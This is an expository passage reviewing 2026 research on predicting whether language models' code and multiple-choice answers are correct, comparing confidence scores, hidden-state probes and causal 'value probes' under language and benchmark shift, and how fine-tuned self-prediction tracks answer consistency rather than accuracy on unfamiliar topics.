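Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared signals from outputs and hidden states on programming tasks. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten solutions per problem and then judged every solution with a single "Yes" or "No". The predictors had two separate targets, whether the program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. These differ when the model correctly rejects a faulty program, since the verdict is right but the program is wrong.

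The researchers trained probes on one programming language and tested them on different problems in another. They also trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, using LiveCodeBench, which has contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

Two of the six predictors rely on a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find it, the researchers copy that part from one program's hidden state, h_s, into another's, h_b:

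h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The six columns of R are directions learned so that, after the replacement, the model gives the first program's verdict for the second. For example, if h_b = (2, 5, 1), h_s = (−3, 0, 4) and R selects only the first number, the result is (−3, 5, 1). A "value probe" is a logistic regression on the hidden state's six coordinates along these directions. The other causal method, counterfactual simulation, inserts a program's coordinates into 16 other runs and measures how consistently their verdicts follow the inserted coordinates.

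The table shows the average AUROC when the language stays the same and when it changes.

| Model and target | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.713 → 0.646 |
| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.861 → 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, program | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

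Confidence predicted errors about as well as before, while the correctness probe's score fell by 0.09 to 0.17. The probe still helped with gpt-oss's verdicts, where confidence was little better than guessing, but it lost its lead on gpt-oss's programs. The value probe was clearly more robust only for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, where it beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063).

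Random sets of six directions did much worse, so that lead doesn't come merely from using six numbers instead of thousands. But coordinates can control the verdict without helping to predict whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the coordinates produced the intended verdict over 90% of the time, yet a probe on them predicted errors no better than one on random directions.

Changing the benchmark reduced the probe's performance more. For verdicts, the correctness probe's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.52 in all four combinations of model and direction. For programs, it was between 0.58 and 0.70, but confidence had about the same AUROC in one case and a higher one in the other three, by up to 0.12.

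Program correctness probably transfers better because much of the signal concerns how hard the problem is. When the language stayed the same, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's state scored 0.891 before the model wrote any code and 0.895 at the end of the code. When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, in a new language, every method's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. The predictors are therefore more useful for choosing which problems need testing than for choosing the best solution to one problem. The exception was gpt-oss without a change of language, where trained methods reached 0.69 to 0.78 on solutions to the same problem.

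Measuring agreement between samples was no more reliable. EigenScore measures how far the hidden states of several solutions spread out, and it needs no training, so it has no training data that could differ from the test data. But it scored 0.504 at predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a LiveCodeBench problem in at least half of its attempts, compared with 0.877 for confidence.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

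In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a predictor learns when it is trained to predict accuracy. They fine-tuned ten language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, rather than training probes on frozen networks. They added a small set of weights and a linear output to each model, so training could change the hidden states as well as how the predictor used them. The target was still the original model's accuracy.

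They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gives to the correct option, and consistency as

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

Training worked well by the usual measure, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy on held-out topics. This averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words. On medical questions, however, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

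Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test set, easy multiplication, closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test set covered new specialties. Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on medical and general exam questions. Arithmetic may be a special case, because the size of the numbers largely determines how hard a problem is. But changes over the course of training support their explanation. Predictions on the medical and general questions tracked consistency first, and later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on new topics.

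The researchers repeated the experiment with the linear output attached halfway through the network. Predictions still tracked consistency, so this signal doesn't depend on reading the answer probabilities at the last layer. The close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. Someone building an error predictor doesn't need hidden states to get the consistency score, though, because they can compute it directly from the option probabilities.

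A predictor that relies on how consistently a model answers will rate the model's confident errors as likely to be correct. On many medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B almost always chose the same wrong option, the trained predictor greatly overestimated the model's accuracy. A probe on a frozen network may well have the same weakness on new topics, because it has less freedom than a fine-tuned model to find a better signal, but the experiment didn't test such a probe. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's false beliefs may be as firm as its true ones, which could make some confident errors impossible to detect from its activations.

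A probe on the finished answer may do better, at least on a familiar task. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and selected the one that a correctness probe rated highest. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those on which Mistral usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The most common answer in that group is wrong by definition, so any method that sometimes selects a different answer can improve accuracy. The probes were also trained on the same task, so the result doesn't show whether they could pick out the rare right answer on a new one.
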